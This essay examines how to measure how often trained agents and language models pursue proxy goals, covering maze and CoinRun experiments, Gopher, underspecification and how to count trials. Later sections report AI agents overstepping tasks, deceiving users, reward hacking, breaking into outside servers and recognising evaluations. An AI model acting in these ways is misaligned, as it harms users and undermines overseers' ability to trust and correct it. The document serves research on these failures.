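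The researchers compared two regret-based methods. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and returns to them. The other also makes small edits to stored levels, so it can produce many variants of a rare level once it finds one. In the corner task, both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when α was 1 per cent, a tenth of the value ordinary training needed.

Both methods have to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best achievable score. When the researchers supplied that score from a program that solves each level, the editing method worked in all three tasks at every positive α they tried, down to 1 level in 100,000. Designers of real systems seldom have such a solver. A more realistic estimate uses the best score the agent has achieved in that level, but with this estimate the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the keys task. High scores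 in levels with few chests seldom happen by chance, so the adversary was given regret estimates that were too low for those levels.

When α was zero, the adversary had no distinguishing levels to find. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and the agents learned the proxy. When the researchers allowed edits that could create distinguishing levels, by moving the cheese or changing the numbers of keys and chests, the editing method prevented the agents from learning the proxy even at α = 0.

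The thresholds depend on how the maze is presented to the agent as well as on the task. In the dish task, the agent's observation encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish slightly easier to learn. When the researchers encoded both positions once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding more copies of the dish's position made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. The 1 per cent figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for another system.

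### Settling the goal after training

All these methods penalise the proxy during training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) instead left the coin at the right-hand end of every rewarded *CoinRun* level and tried to determine the goal later, using ACE, a proprietary algorithm that looks for different explanations of the same rewards.

The agent first trained in the usual way. It then explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and saved images from its first 50 time steps in each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with random coins, using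 its own estimate of the chosen reward.

The researchers tested this agent and three others on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The simple program's score shows how often an agent collects the coin just by running into it. The standard agent's small advantage over that program could come from avoiding monsters and lava. ACE's advantage is larger, and its behaviour also fits the coin goal better. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely even though the coin was behind the agent, while the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin.

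Armstrong and colleagues say that their agent used no new reward information. The levels gave it none, but the person did by choosing which of the two rewards was correct. The agent had also seen and practised in levels of the new kind. The comparison includes no agent trained on the true reward in those levels, so it is hard to judge how close 71.70 per cent comes to the best possible result.

Even so, the experiment weakens the idea that designers must foresee the proxy before training. They may be able to wait until the agent meets a situation in which its training supports two different goals, and choose between them at that point. This works only if the intended goal is among the algorithm's candidates and someone is available to choose before the agent does harm.

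### Successes outside small games

Neural networks routinely do well on new data, but most tests of this include no situations where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy would lead to different behavior, so they could not have revealed a proxy.

Language models provide one success of this kind. As a reader points out in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, assistants can follow instructions in other languages even though their instruction-following training data was in English. This rules out the proxy of following only English instructions, but it doesn't distinguish a model that tries to help from one that tries to sound helpful, since both would respond to instructions in French.

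Researchers can easily stop testing too soon to detect a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples in which it asked the user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, and those results alone would have suggested that it had learned the intended task. But when asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

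Gopher learned this from examples in its prompt, with no change to the network, so the case is only loosely comparable to an agent trained by reward. It does show that a result can depend on which new situations the testers choose. The model failed on only one of the three new kinds of expression, and testers who left that kind out would have seen no failures.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar split. In a grid world where a locked door blocked the way, a language model agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. In another version, a goal-like object that had no use still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The paper conjectures that the instructions competed with associations from the model's earlier training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Very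 broad training had presumably made the agent competent at such tasks, but it may also have caused the distraction.

### Features that nobody varies

In Section 2's formula for the overall rate of proxy goals, qp + (1 − q)r, r is the chance of a proxy when training does separate it from the intended goal. The successes with coins and cheese suggest that r can be low. They don't measure q, the share of set-ups in which training fails to separate the intended goal from some easy proxy, because in each case the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

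Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate every relevant kind of variety. Designers have failed to do so even in image classification, a much simpler problem than acting in the world. One system for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another, which looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays, was influenced by which hospital had taken the image. The training images varied in many ways, but not in the ways that would have broken these links. Shah and colleagues expect it to be even harder to vary every feature that would otherwise stay fixed throughout an agent's training.

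An agent's competence in varied conditions also doesn't show that it has the right goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses a result by Richens and Everitt, who proved that an agent that stays capable across enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. Their proof takes the agent's goal as given. If training doesn't distinguish between two goals, an agent can learn an accurate model of the world and use it to pursue the wrong goal.

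A defender of varied training can reply that most fixed features do no harm. Every CoinRun level has gravity, but it would be strange for training to produce an agent that stopped pursuing coins without it. Only features that support an easy proxy need to vary, and they may not need to vary over their full range. For Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese only within a limited area around the corner, in some of the training levels. Regret-based training sometimes produced agents that found cheese anywhere in the maze, but ordinary training did not, whatever the size of the area.

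Programs can also search for failures no designer has thought of, but only by varying what the simulator can change. A regret-based adversary could find the green doors in a simulated town, but it could not discover that the robot depends on dry weather if the simulator has no rain.

Designers can correct some proxies after they appear by letting the agent keep learning, provided it can recover from its failures. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test. As it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of its worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and the forest recovered. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent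 drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

A proxy that an agent learned early may also be hard to remove. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that learned to seek one object in a maze and then trained on a second. They kept some attraction to the first object's colour and shape. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned less about what was new in the second. But the first object was absent from the maze during the second stage of training, so the agents never lost reward by chasing it. The result shows that a goal can persist when later training doesn't penalise it, which is less worrying than persistence under a penalty.

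Language models may also recognise that a situation is a test, which is a further difficulty. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training them on many generated scenarios about critical decisions, such as one in which a user argues that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. In a comment on the proposal, a reader objects that Anthropic seems to have done something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became more aware of being evaluated. Another comment suggests that the scenarios may have been too few and too similar. If so, more variety might still help, but the developers would need to measure the improvement with a test that the model did not recognise as one.

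## The view that a rate holds only for one training set-up

How much variety an agent needs differs from task to task. In one maze, it even depended on how many times the agent's observation encoded the position of a dish. Some people conclude from such differences that there is no general rate of proxy goals. On this view, a rate applies only to one training set-up, and changing any part of that set-up may change the rate.

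Shah and colleagues come close to this view. They say their account of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict whether training will yield the intended goal or a proxy, only that both can occur. They add that inductive biases will typically make one outcome much more likely than the other. A given set-up might therefore have a rate near 0 or near 100 per cent, and a slightly different one might have a rate near the other extreme.

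The underlying problem is *underspecification*, meaning that several solutions fit the training data equally well, so good results in training don't determine which one the designers get. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones. Image classifiers don't pursue goals, so this experiment isn't direct evidence about proxies, but training can leave an agent's goal undetermined in the same way.

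### A thousand agents in a small maze

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated how much an agent's goal depends on the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified a maze in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line had chosen a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. They trained over 1,000 agents in the simplified maze and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

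Training one agent in the original maze took about 40 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers cut this to about 40 minutes, mainly by shrinking the maze to 5 by 5 squares. They also removed the dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and redrew the objects in pure colours.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. The researchers trained each agent for 10 million steps, then tested it on the same 1,000 new levels, recording which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent took 4 steps on average and a random agent took 96, so short episodes showed that an agent was still competent. Agents stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time on their way to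 the line, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference for it.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents remained competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several were just as competent but had no preference. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. With a blue line, some agents were no longer competent.

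If the designers had wanted the agents to seek lines, most of these agents would appear to have learned a proxy in a test with red lines, but far fewer of the same agents would in a test with green lines. So even a report of the rate for a single training set-up has to specify the test.

### Why the colour of the line mattered

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both, and nothing in training favours either grid. A green line looks exactly like a yellow one in the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying mainly on green went for the green line, while those relying on red went for the gem.

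If these agents rely on the green grid, neither "seek yellow things" nor "seek lines" describes them well. They may appear to choose by colour when the alternative is a red line, and by shape when it is a green line.

The background textures contained uneven amounts of the three colours, which might explain why red and green lines gave such different results. To check, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two colours were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids.

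If the colour grid explains the choice, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. In a regression across the agents, the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

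Another result doesn't fit the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line was visible in only one grid. They expected no goal misgeneralization, but when the agents could choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which the researchers don't explain.

The largest batch consisted of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers had searched the results of 11 different tests for oddities, so they were likely to find some unusual agent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is also wide, from about 0.005 to 1.1 per cent. Still, a smaller experiment could easily miss such a rare outcome. If 1 run in 512 produces such an agent, a batch of 100 runs will contain none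 about 82 per cent of the time.

### A flaw in the original test

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that objects in the original maze can disappear when the program shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the red line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In many of the original tests, the agent therefore could not see the line it was thought to be rejecting.

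A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the objects disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see. Only the gem is visible in 40 per cent of levels, and the agent takes it in half of the levels where both objects or neither are visible. It therefore chooses the gem about 65 per cent of the time.

That is well below 89 per cent, and most agents in the simplified maze still preferred the gem to the red line when both were visible. The flaw makes the original figure unreliable, but the preference seems real.

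### Changing the data or the network

Changing the training data can have a much larger effect than changing the seed. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* with small language models that learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule in English is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, but in the training questions, moving the first auxiliary always gave the same result. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does".

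The models also practised copying statements without changing them. All 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule when none of these statements had a clause embedded in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, but the models strongly favoured the correct rule when all of the statements had one. With some mixtures of the two kinds, the runs that stabilised applied the correct rule either almost always or almost never, and other runs kept switching during training.

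Copying a statement never shows which verb to move to form a question, so every version of the training data left the question task ambiguous. Yet the share of runs that learned the correct rule ranged from none to most across the versions. In the earlier formula, p is the chance of a proxy when training doesn't separate the goals. If grammatical rules are a fair guide to goals, p can vary greatly between set-ups, and we can learn little about its value in one game by measuring it in another.

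The rate also depends on the number of layers in the network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules for a valid string: equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or proper nesting. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings, and two-layer networks leaned more towards nesting.

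The researchers also varied weight decay, which discourages large weights in the network. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule, and one- and three-layer networks towards the counting rule. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on such settings. This is a problem for any argument that agents will usually learn proxies because proxies are simpler, and equally for any argument that simplicity favours the intended goal.

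A preference can even reverse between training set-ups. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports that shape tended to influence its maze agents more than colour, the opposite of the 2022 result. The training algorithm can also determine the outcome, as it did when Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary with regret-based training.

### Predicting one set-up from another

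A rate can depend on the set-up and still be predictable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses a simple model of how preferences develop, with 57 parameters fitted to the behaviour of 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents trained on a single object also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two objects in succession. However, all the agents had the same kind of network, and the researchers trained each with only one seed.

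Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ran a similar experiment on language models learning to write code. It studied reward hacking rather than proxy goals, but it included an unusually large number of runs, 325 across 33 training recipes. Each recipe specified the starting model, the order of the coding problems and settings such as the learning rate. The researchers recorded the first training step at which at least 50% of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. This step varied between recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe, and models that exploited loopholes more often at the start didn't always reach the 50% mark sooner.

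They then fitted a simulator to 10 runs of a small model and used it to predict eight recipes for a larger one. Its estimates of the median step were off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. But all the recipes drew on the same pool of coding problems, so the result supports prediction within one environment and leaves open whether anyone could predict a coding agent's behaviour from results in mazes.

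Differences between seeds might also shrink as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But the study compared the models' predictions of the next piece of text, and two models could agree closely on ordinary text yet behave differently in a situation that distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy. D'Amour and colleagues warn that changing the seed explores only some of the solutions that fit the training data, so agreement between seeds doesn't rule out other solutions.

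### Averaging over set-ups

Someone who wants a general rate can accept all of this and reply that rates for single set-ups can still be averaged. Death rates differ greatly between hospitals, but a country still has an overall hospital death rate. If set-up s has a rate p_s and makes up a share w_s of some population of set-ups, the overall rate is

Σ_s w_s p_s

This reply is correct if someone can say what the population is. An average of 40 per cent might not match any single set-up, if most have rates near 0 or 100. It would still be a reasonable starting estimate for a new set-up if we knew only that it came from that population.

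Researchers could estimate a rate for a population such as every agent that one company trained for release last year, since someone could list those agents. A population of all possible set-ups wouldn't work, because nothing determines how much weight each should get. The researchers would need to draw agents from the list at random, without knowing which had learned a proxy. The designers would have to write down the intended goal before the tests, so that nobody could decide afterwards whether a choice like the yellow gem counted as a success.

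The tests also need a sampling rule. Without one, researchers could raise or lower the rate by choosing to test with red lines or green ones. Shah and colleagues propose varying the features that stay fixed in training, which could provide such a rule if researchers drew the features at random from a list rather than picking those they already suspected.

The maze experiments are not such a sample. The thousand or so agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained came from six set-ups, which differed only in the colour of the line and the background. Training more agents in those six would make their rates more precise but wouldn't provide evidence about other tasks. One run from each of several hundred randomly chosen set-ups would give an unbiased estimate of the average rate across set-ups, though it wouldn't show how much each set-up's result depended on the seed. Avoiding repeated runs makes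 this approach more practical for the largest models, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider infeasible to retrain many times with different seeds.

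## What counts as one trial

In their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 512 maze agents on 1,000 levels in each of 11 tests. The experiment had over 5.6 million test episodes, but only 512 training runs and one training set-up. Anyone calculating a proxy rate has to choose which of these to count as a trial.

### Five possible denominators

| One trial is | The rate answers this question |
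|---|---|
| A training set-up | If designers build a new set-up, how likely is it to produce an agent with a proxy goal? |
| A training run | If designers train another agent in the same set-up, how likely is that agent to have a proxy goal? |
| A test episode | How consistently does an agent pursue the proxy when the two goals conflict? |
| A deployed session | How often will users see the agent pursue the proxy at the expense of the intended goal? |
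| A feature held fixed in training | If something that never changed in training changes later, how likely is the change to expose a proxy goal? |

Most of the percentages from the 2022 game experiments, such as the 89 per cent for the yellow gem, are shares of episodes, so they describe how particular agents behaved rather than what training usually produces.

An average over episodes can be misleading even for a single agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that some of their agents solved more than half of the test levels as quickly as usual but got stuck in the rest. Such an agent might have a mean of 200 steps but a median of 4. This was rare in their experiments.

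Deployed sessions are further removed from the question of what training produces. A company can train a language model once and serve copies of it to all its users, so ten million sessions may come from one training run. The session rate also depends on where people use the agent. Let a be the share of sessions that run an agent with the proxy goal, d the share of those sessions in which the proxy and the intended goal conflict, and c the share of those conflicts in which the agent follows the proxy. The rate per session is then

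a × d × c

Suppose every delivery robot in a fleet always goes to blue doors, but 1 parcel in 50 is addressed to a door of another colour. Then a and c are both 1, d is 0.02, and 2 per cent of parcels go astray. If the company moves the fleet to a town where half the parcels are addressed to doors of another colour, the figure rises to 50 per cent, although the robots are the same.

### Ten set-ups and 145 agents

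The proxy rate can depend heavily on whether each training set-up or each training run counts as one trial. Suppose researchers build ten set-ups, and each run trains one agent. They train 5 agents in each of the first nine set-ups, and all 45 pursue the intended goal. They train 100 agents in the tenth, and all 100 pursue the proxy. The proxy rate is 1 in 10 (10 per cent) if they count set-ups, but 100 in 145 (69 per cent) if they count runs.

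Both figures are correct. A customer who picks one of the 145 finished agents at random has a 69 per cent chance of getting one that pursues the proxy. But a company about to build an eleventh set-up of the same general kind should start from 10 per cent, because it has no reason to weight one of the ten set-ups twenty times as heavily as each of the others.

The 69 per cent also depends on how many runs the researchers did in each set-up. If they had stopped after 5 runs in the tenth set-up, the rate by run would have been 5 in 50, or 10 per cent. Researchers often have good reason to train many agents in a set-up where something has gone wrong, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with the maze. Pooling all published runs would give those set-ups extra weight.

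Counting runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is, too. If the 145 runs were independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the proxy rate would be roughly 61 to 76 per cent. With ten set-ups as the trials, it is about 0.3 to 45 per cent. Survey statisticians use a standard formula to work out how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth. If there are n runs in all, m in each set-up, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same set-up, the sample is worth

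n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten set-ups with 5 runs each give n = 50, but the effective number of observations depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same set-up. If runs of the same set-up always agree, ρ is 1 and the 50 runs count as only 10 observations. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 17. They count as 50 only if ρ is 0, meaning that one run's result doesn't help predict another's from the same set-up. In the grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues, all 50 runs with one version of the training data failed to learn the correct rule, so a high ρ seems possible for some families of set-ups.

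Averaging within each set-up first is one way to use repeated runs without giving any set-up extra weight. A set-up in which 40 of 100 agents pursue the proxy then counts as 0.4 of a case, and a set-up with 5 runs has the same weight as one with 100.

### Agents whose tests could not reveal a proxy

The calculation should exclude any agent that researchers never tested in a situation where the intended goal and the proxy would lead to different behavior. Such an agent's results fit both goals, so it can't be counted as having pursued either one.

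Suppose a company has 20 delivery robots and sends 10 of them to streets where the labelled door is not blue. Six go to the blue door and four go to the labelled one. The other 10 work only on streets where the labelled door is blue, and they deliver every parcel correctly. The proxy rate among the first 10 robots is 60 per cent (6 in 10). Counting the other 10 as successes would lower the rate to 30 per cent (6 in 20), even though their deliveries don't show whether they follow the label or the colour.

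Leaving out the untested robots can also mislead, because the 60 per cent applies to the whole fleet only if they resemble the tested ones. They may not if, for example, the company tested the 10 it already suspected. Without any assumption about the untested robots, the company knows only that between 6 and 16 of its 20 robots, or 30 to 80 per cent, seek blue doors.

Trials in which the agent fails because it lacks the capability to succeed should be reported separately, not counted as pursuing the intended goal or a proxy. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

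Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents separately on distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels, and used the distinguishing levels to judge whether an agent had learned the proxy. Most reinforcement learning results aren't divided this way. *HackAtari* (2024) makes this point about Atari video games, which it calls by far the most used benchmark in the field. The standard games have no variations, so researchers must alter them to test for a misgeneralized goal.

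### Varying what training held fixed

Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so those examples provide little information about how likely it is. For this reason, they proposed measuring what fraction of fixed features produce a proxy goal.

In a small example from their own work, the fixed feature was the length of an episode, which a designer might easily leave off a list of things to vary. In a grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point whenever a monster caught it. A shield earned no points but protected the agent, and a monster that ran into a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. The researchers trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and then tested it for 200 steps. In the longer test, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting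 shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained in episodes of 200.

A full study could start with a simulator, because its list of settings is finite. The researchers would write down the intended goal and list every setting that stays constant in training. They would pick some of these settings at random and choose a new value for each by a fixed rule. After training several agents with the settings unchanged, they would test each agent with one setting changed at a time. They would also train a comparison agent with that setting varied from the start. If the comparison agent did well, they would know the changed task was still possible, as it was for the agents with longer episodes.

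To answer Shah and colleagues' question, researchers would count each setting, rather than each agent, as one trial. For each setting they changed, they would record whether the original agents still pursued the intended goal, competently pursued something else, or stopped functioning. Suppose the simulated delivery town has 40 fixed settings. Changing 30 of them makes no difference, changing 7 makes the robots break down, and changing the other 3, including door colour, reveals a proxy. The answer would be 3 in 40, or 7.5 per cent. The 30 harmless settings belong in the denominator, even if some of them, such as gravity, don't separate the intended goal from any plausible proxy, because changes that do no harm are part of what the study is trying to measure.

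A low fraction of harmful settings doesn't imply a low risk. If each of the 3 harmful settings has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing during a year of deployment, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Changes can also cause trouble in combination, and 40 settings make 780 pairs.

The count also depends on how researchers divide the world into features. Weather could be one feature, or rain, snow and fog could be three. A simulator's list of settings determines the division somewhat arbitrarily, and no such list exists outside a simulator. Shah and colleagues' examples of fixed features include the absence of a major world war and cheap clean water in developed countries. Nobody can vary those in a test, except perhaps by describing them to a language model.

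No one seems to have carried out the proposal as stated. The nearest attempt is by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They expanded HackAtari to more than 224 variations of over 33 games, made by altering a game's memory while it runs. Most variations are meant to make the game easier or leave it about as hard. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. In Pong, the computer opponent normally moves up and down with the ball, and one variation keeps the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents trained on ordinary Pong did worse in this variation because they had learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's.

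The researchers tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and all did significantly worse overall than on the originals. They also compared agents with people on 15 games, using one variation of each. About 130 volunteers practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the deep-learning method that held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

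That two-thirds is not the fraction Shah and colleagues asked for. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and because they expected people to handle them well. They also measured scores rather than goals. The Pong agent may still be trying to return the ball but have lost the cue it used to locate the ball, which would be a capability failure. The researchers mention a clearer sign of a different goal in Kangaroo, where agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the kangaroo's child. But punching enemies earns points in that game, so the reward may explain the preference.

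Researchers could still get a better estimate from the collection by drawing variations from it at random and recording what each agent does as well as how many points it loses.

### Lists of incidents

The best-known evidence on the language model agents that people now use at work comes from lists of incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It had 44 entries in May 2026. That July, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR adds cases as it finds them, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the total as 44.

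The catalogue shows that such behaviour occurs, since one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that agents never do something. It also gives some idea of how serious the behaviour has been. In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

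But the entries don't include every incident METR knows about, let alone every one that happened. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of models' capabilities, in which it judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and listed those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 21 come from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models, so the list can't show whether Anthropic's models misbehave more than those of companies that publish less. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.

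A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports that users posted online between January 2025 and June 2026. According to *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026), a language model sorted the reports into 14 overlapping categories, and nobody verified every report. Only 6.0 per cent are in the "reward hacking" category. The largest category, with 43.4 per cent, is for agents that did the task but also took unauthorised actions.

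These are shares of reports, so they can help a developer see which complaints recur and what kinds of damage users describe, but they don't measure how likely a session is to go wrong. Vaughan points out that the number of sessions is unknown. If people ran 10 million agent sessions in those 18 months, there was one report for about every 2,800 sessions; if they ran 10 billion, there was one for every 2.8 million.

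Even with that number, we could only calculate how often misbehaviour is reported, not how often agents pursue proxy goals. An agent that deletes the wrong folder might have pursued a proxy, or it might have misread the instruction. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out the agent's written reasoning and browser history. Those records could often help distinguish the two explanations.

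### Incidents with a known number of tests

Some organisations report how many tests they ran, but the rate still depends on the choice of denominator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave seven models a total of 122 attempts at a cybersecurity test. Each attempt was one test episode with a finished model, not a training run. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that models took 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, across 10 attempts. Those 10 attempts are 8 per cent of the total, but 29 per cent of the models went out of scope (two of the seven). Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 attempts. If the institute had divided the attempts equally among the models, Mythos 5 would have gone out of scope in about half of its own.

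Anthropic's figures vary far more with the denominator. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company says it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had affected outside organisations, or about one per 47,000 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, wider search that found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. The incidents all occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and most of the other transcripts presumably gave the model no comparable opportunity. To estimate how often a model attacks real systems when it has the chance, Anthropic would have to count only the runs that offered that chance. There must be far fewer of those, so the rate would be much higher.

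## How to score agents that pursue a goal only partly or only sometimes

To calculate a proxy rate, researchers also have to decide which agents pursued the proxy. This was easy for the CoinRun agent, which ran through the end wall all 114 times it got there. Some other well-documented agents behaved in ways that fell between the two goals, and others switched between goals from one situation to the next.

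### Agents that land between two goals

In Monster Gridworld, for example, agents trained on 25-step episodes went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit this training, from preferring shields only when monsters are present, as intended, to always preferring them. Training contained information that separates the two, since the agent sometimes earned a point for an apple but never for a shield. But an agent anywhere on the spectrum would have done well in training, because monsters were almost always around.

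In the 200-step tests, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected too many shields, but didn't pursue them as single-mindedly as they could have. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved as intended and, once the monsters were gone, picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

Neither "intended goal" nor "proxy goal" describes the 25-step agents well. The published results are also averages over eight agents, because the researchers trained ten and dropped the best and the worst. Eight agents with a moderate preference for shields could produce the same average as four that always preferred shields and four that behaved as intended. The proxy rate would be 50 per cent for the split group but could be 0 or 100 per cent for the moderate group, depending on how strong a preference the researchers counted as pursuing the proxy.

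An agent can also learn part of a goal correctly. In a toy example from the same paper, an assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices by weighting cost, number of stops and flying at night. The customer's weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which explain her past choices equally well. It is right that she dislikes stops, but it acts as though she likes expensive flights and night flights. If researchers tested it only on flights that differed in the number of stops, it would appear to have learned her preferences perfectly.

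### Agents that change as they learn

The result can also depend on when researchers test the agent. In the game Tree Gridworld, the agent cut down its forest before it learned to leave some trees standing. Each world holds up to ten trees. By the paper's formula, the chance that a new tree appears at each step is about 29 per cent with nine trees standing, 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none.

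Shah and colleagues measured how eagerly the agent chopped when n trees were standing. They called this its affinity for trees:

affinity = (ρ_agent − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random)

Here ρ is the score in a 200-step trial in which trees grow back at once. An affinity of 0 means the agent chops no more trees than an agent moving at random, and 1 means it chops as many as an agent that always goes for trees.

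When the agent first became good at chopping, it had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. Later, its affinity at one to three trees fell to nearly 0, and the trees recovered. Eventually it left trees alone when six or fewer were standing and chopped eagerly when there were seven or more.

Researchers who tested this agent at its first peak in reward would have recorded a proxy goal, chopping as fast as possible, but later they would have recorded the intended goal of chopping sustainably. Anyone who reports a proxy rate for agents that keep learning therefore has to say when the agents were tested.

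### Gopher's needless questions

The language model Gopher also looks like a mixed case. It asked needless questions about sums with no unknowns, but the right questions about expressions with one, two or three. Someone who weighted these four kinds of expression equally might say that it pursued the intended goal 75 per cent of the time.

However, most of these expressions can't separate the intended goal from the proxy of asking at least one question before answering, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever there is something to ask. Only expressions with no unknowns are distinguishing situations for this proxy, and on those Gopher followed the proxy. For the proxy of asking exactly two questions, expressions with one or three unknowns are distinguishing too, and Gopher's behaviour on them rules that proxy out. A score of 75 per cent would combine evidence about two different proxies.

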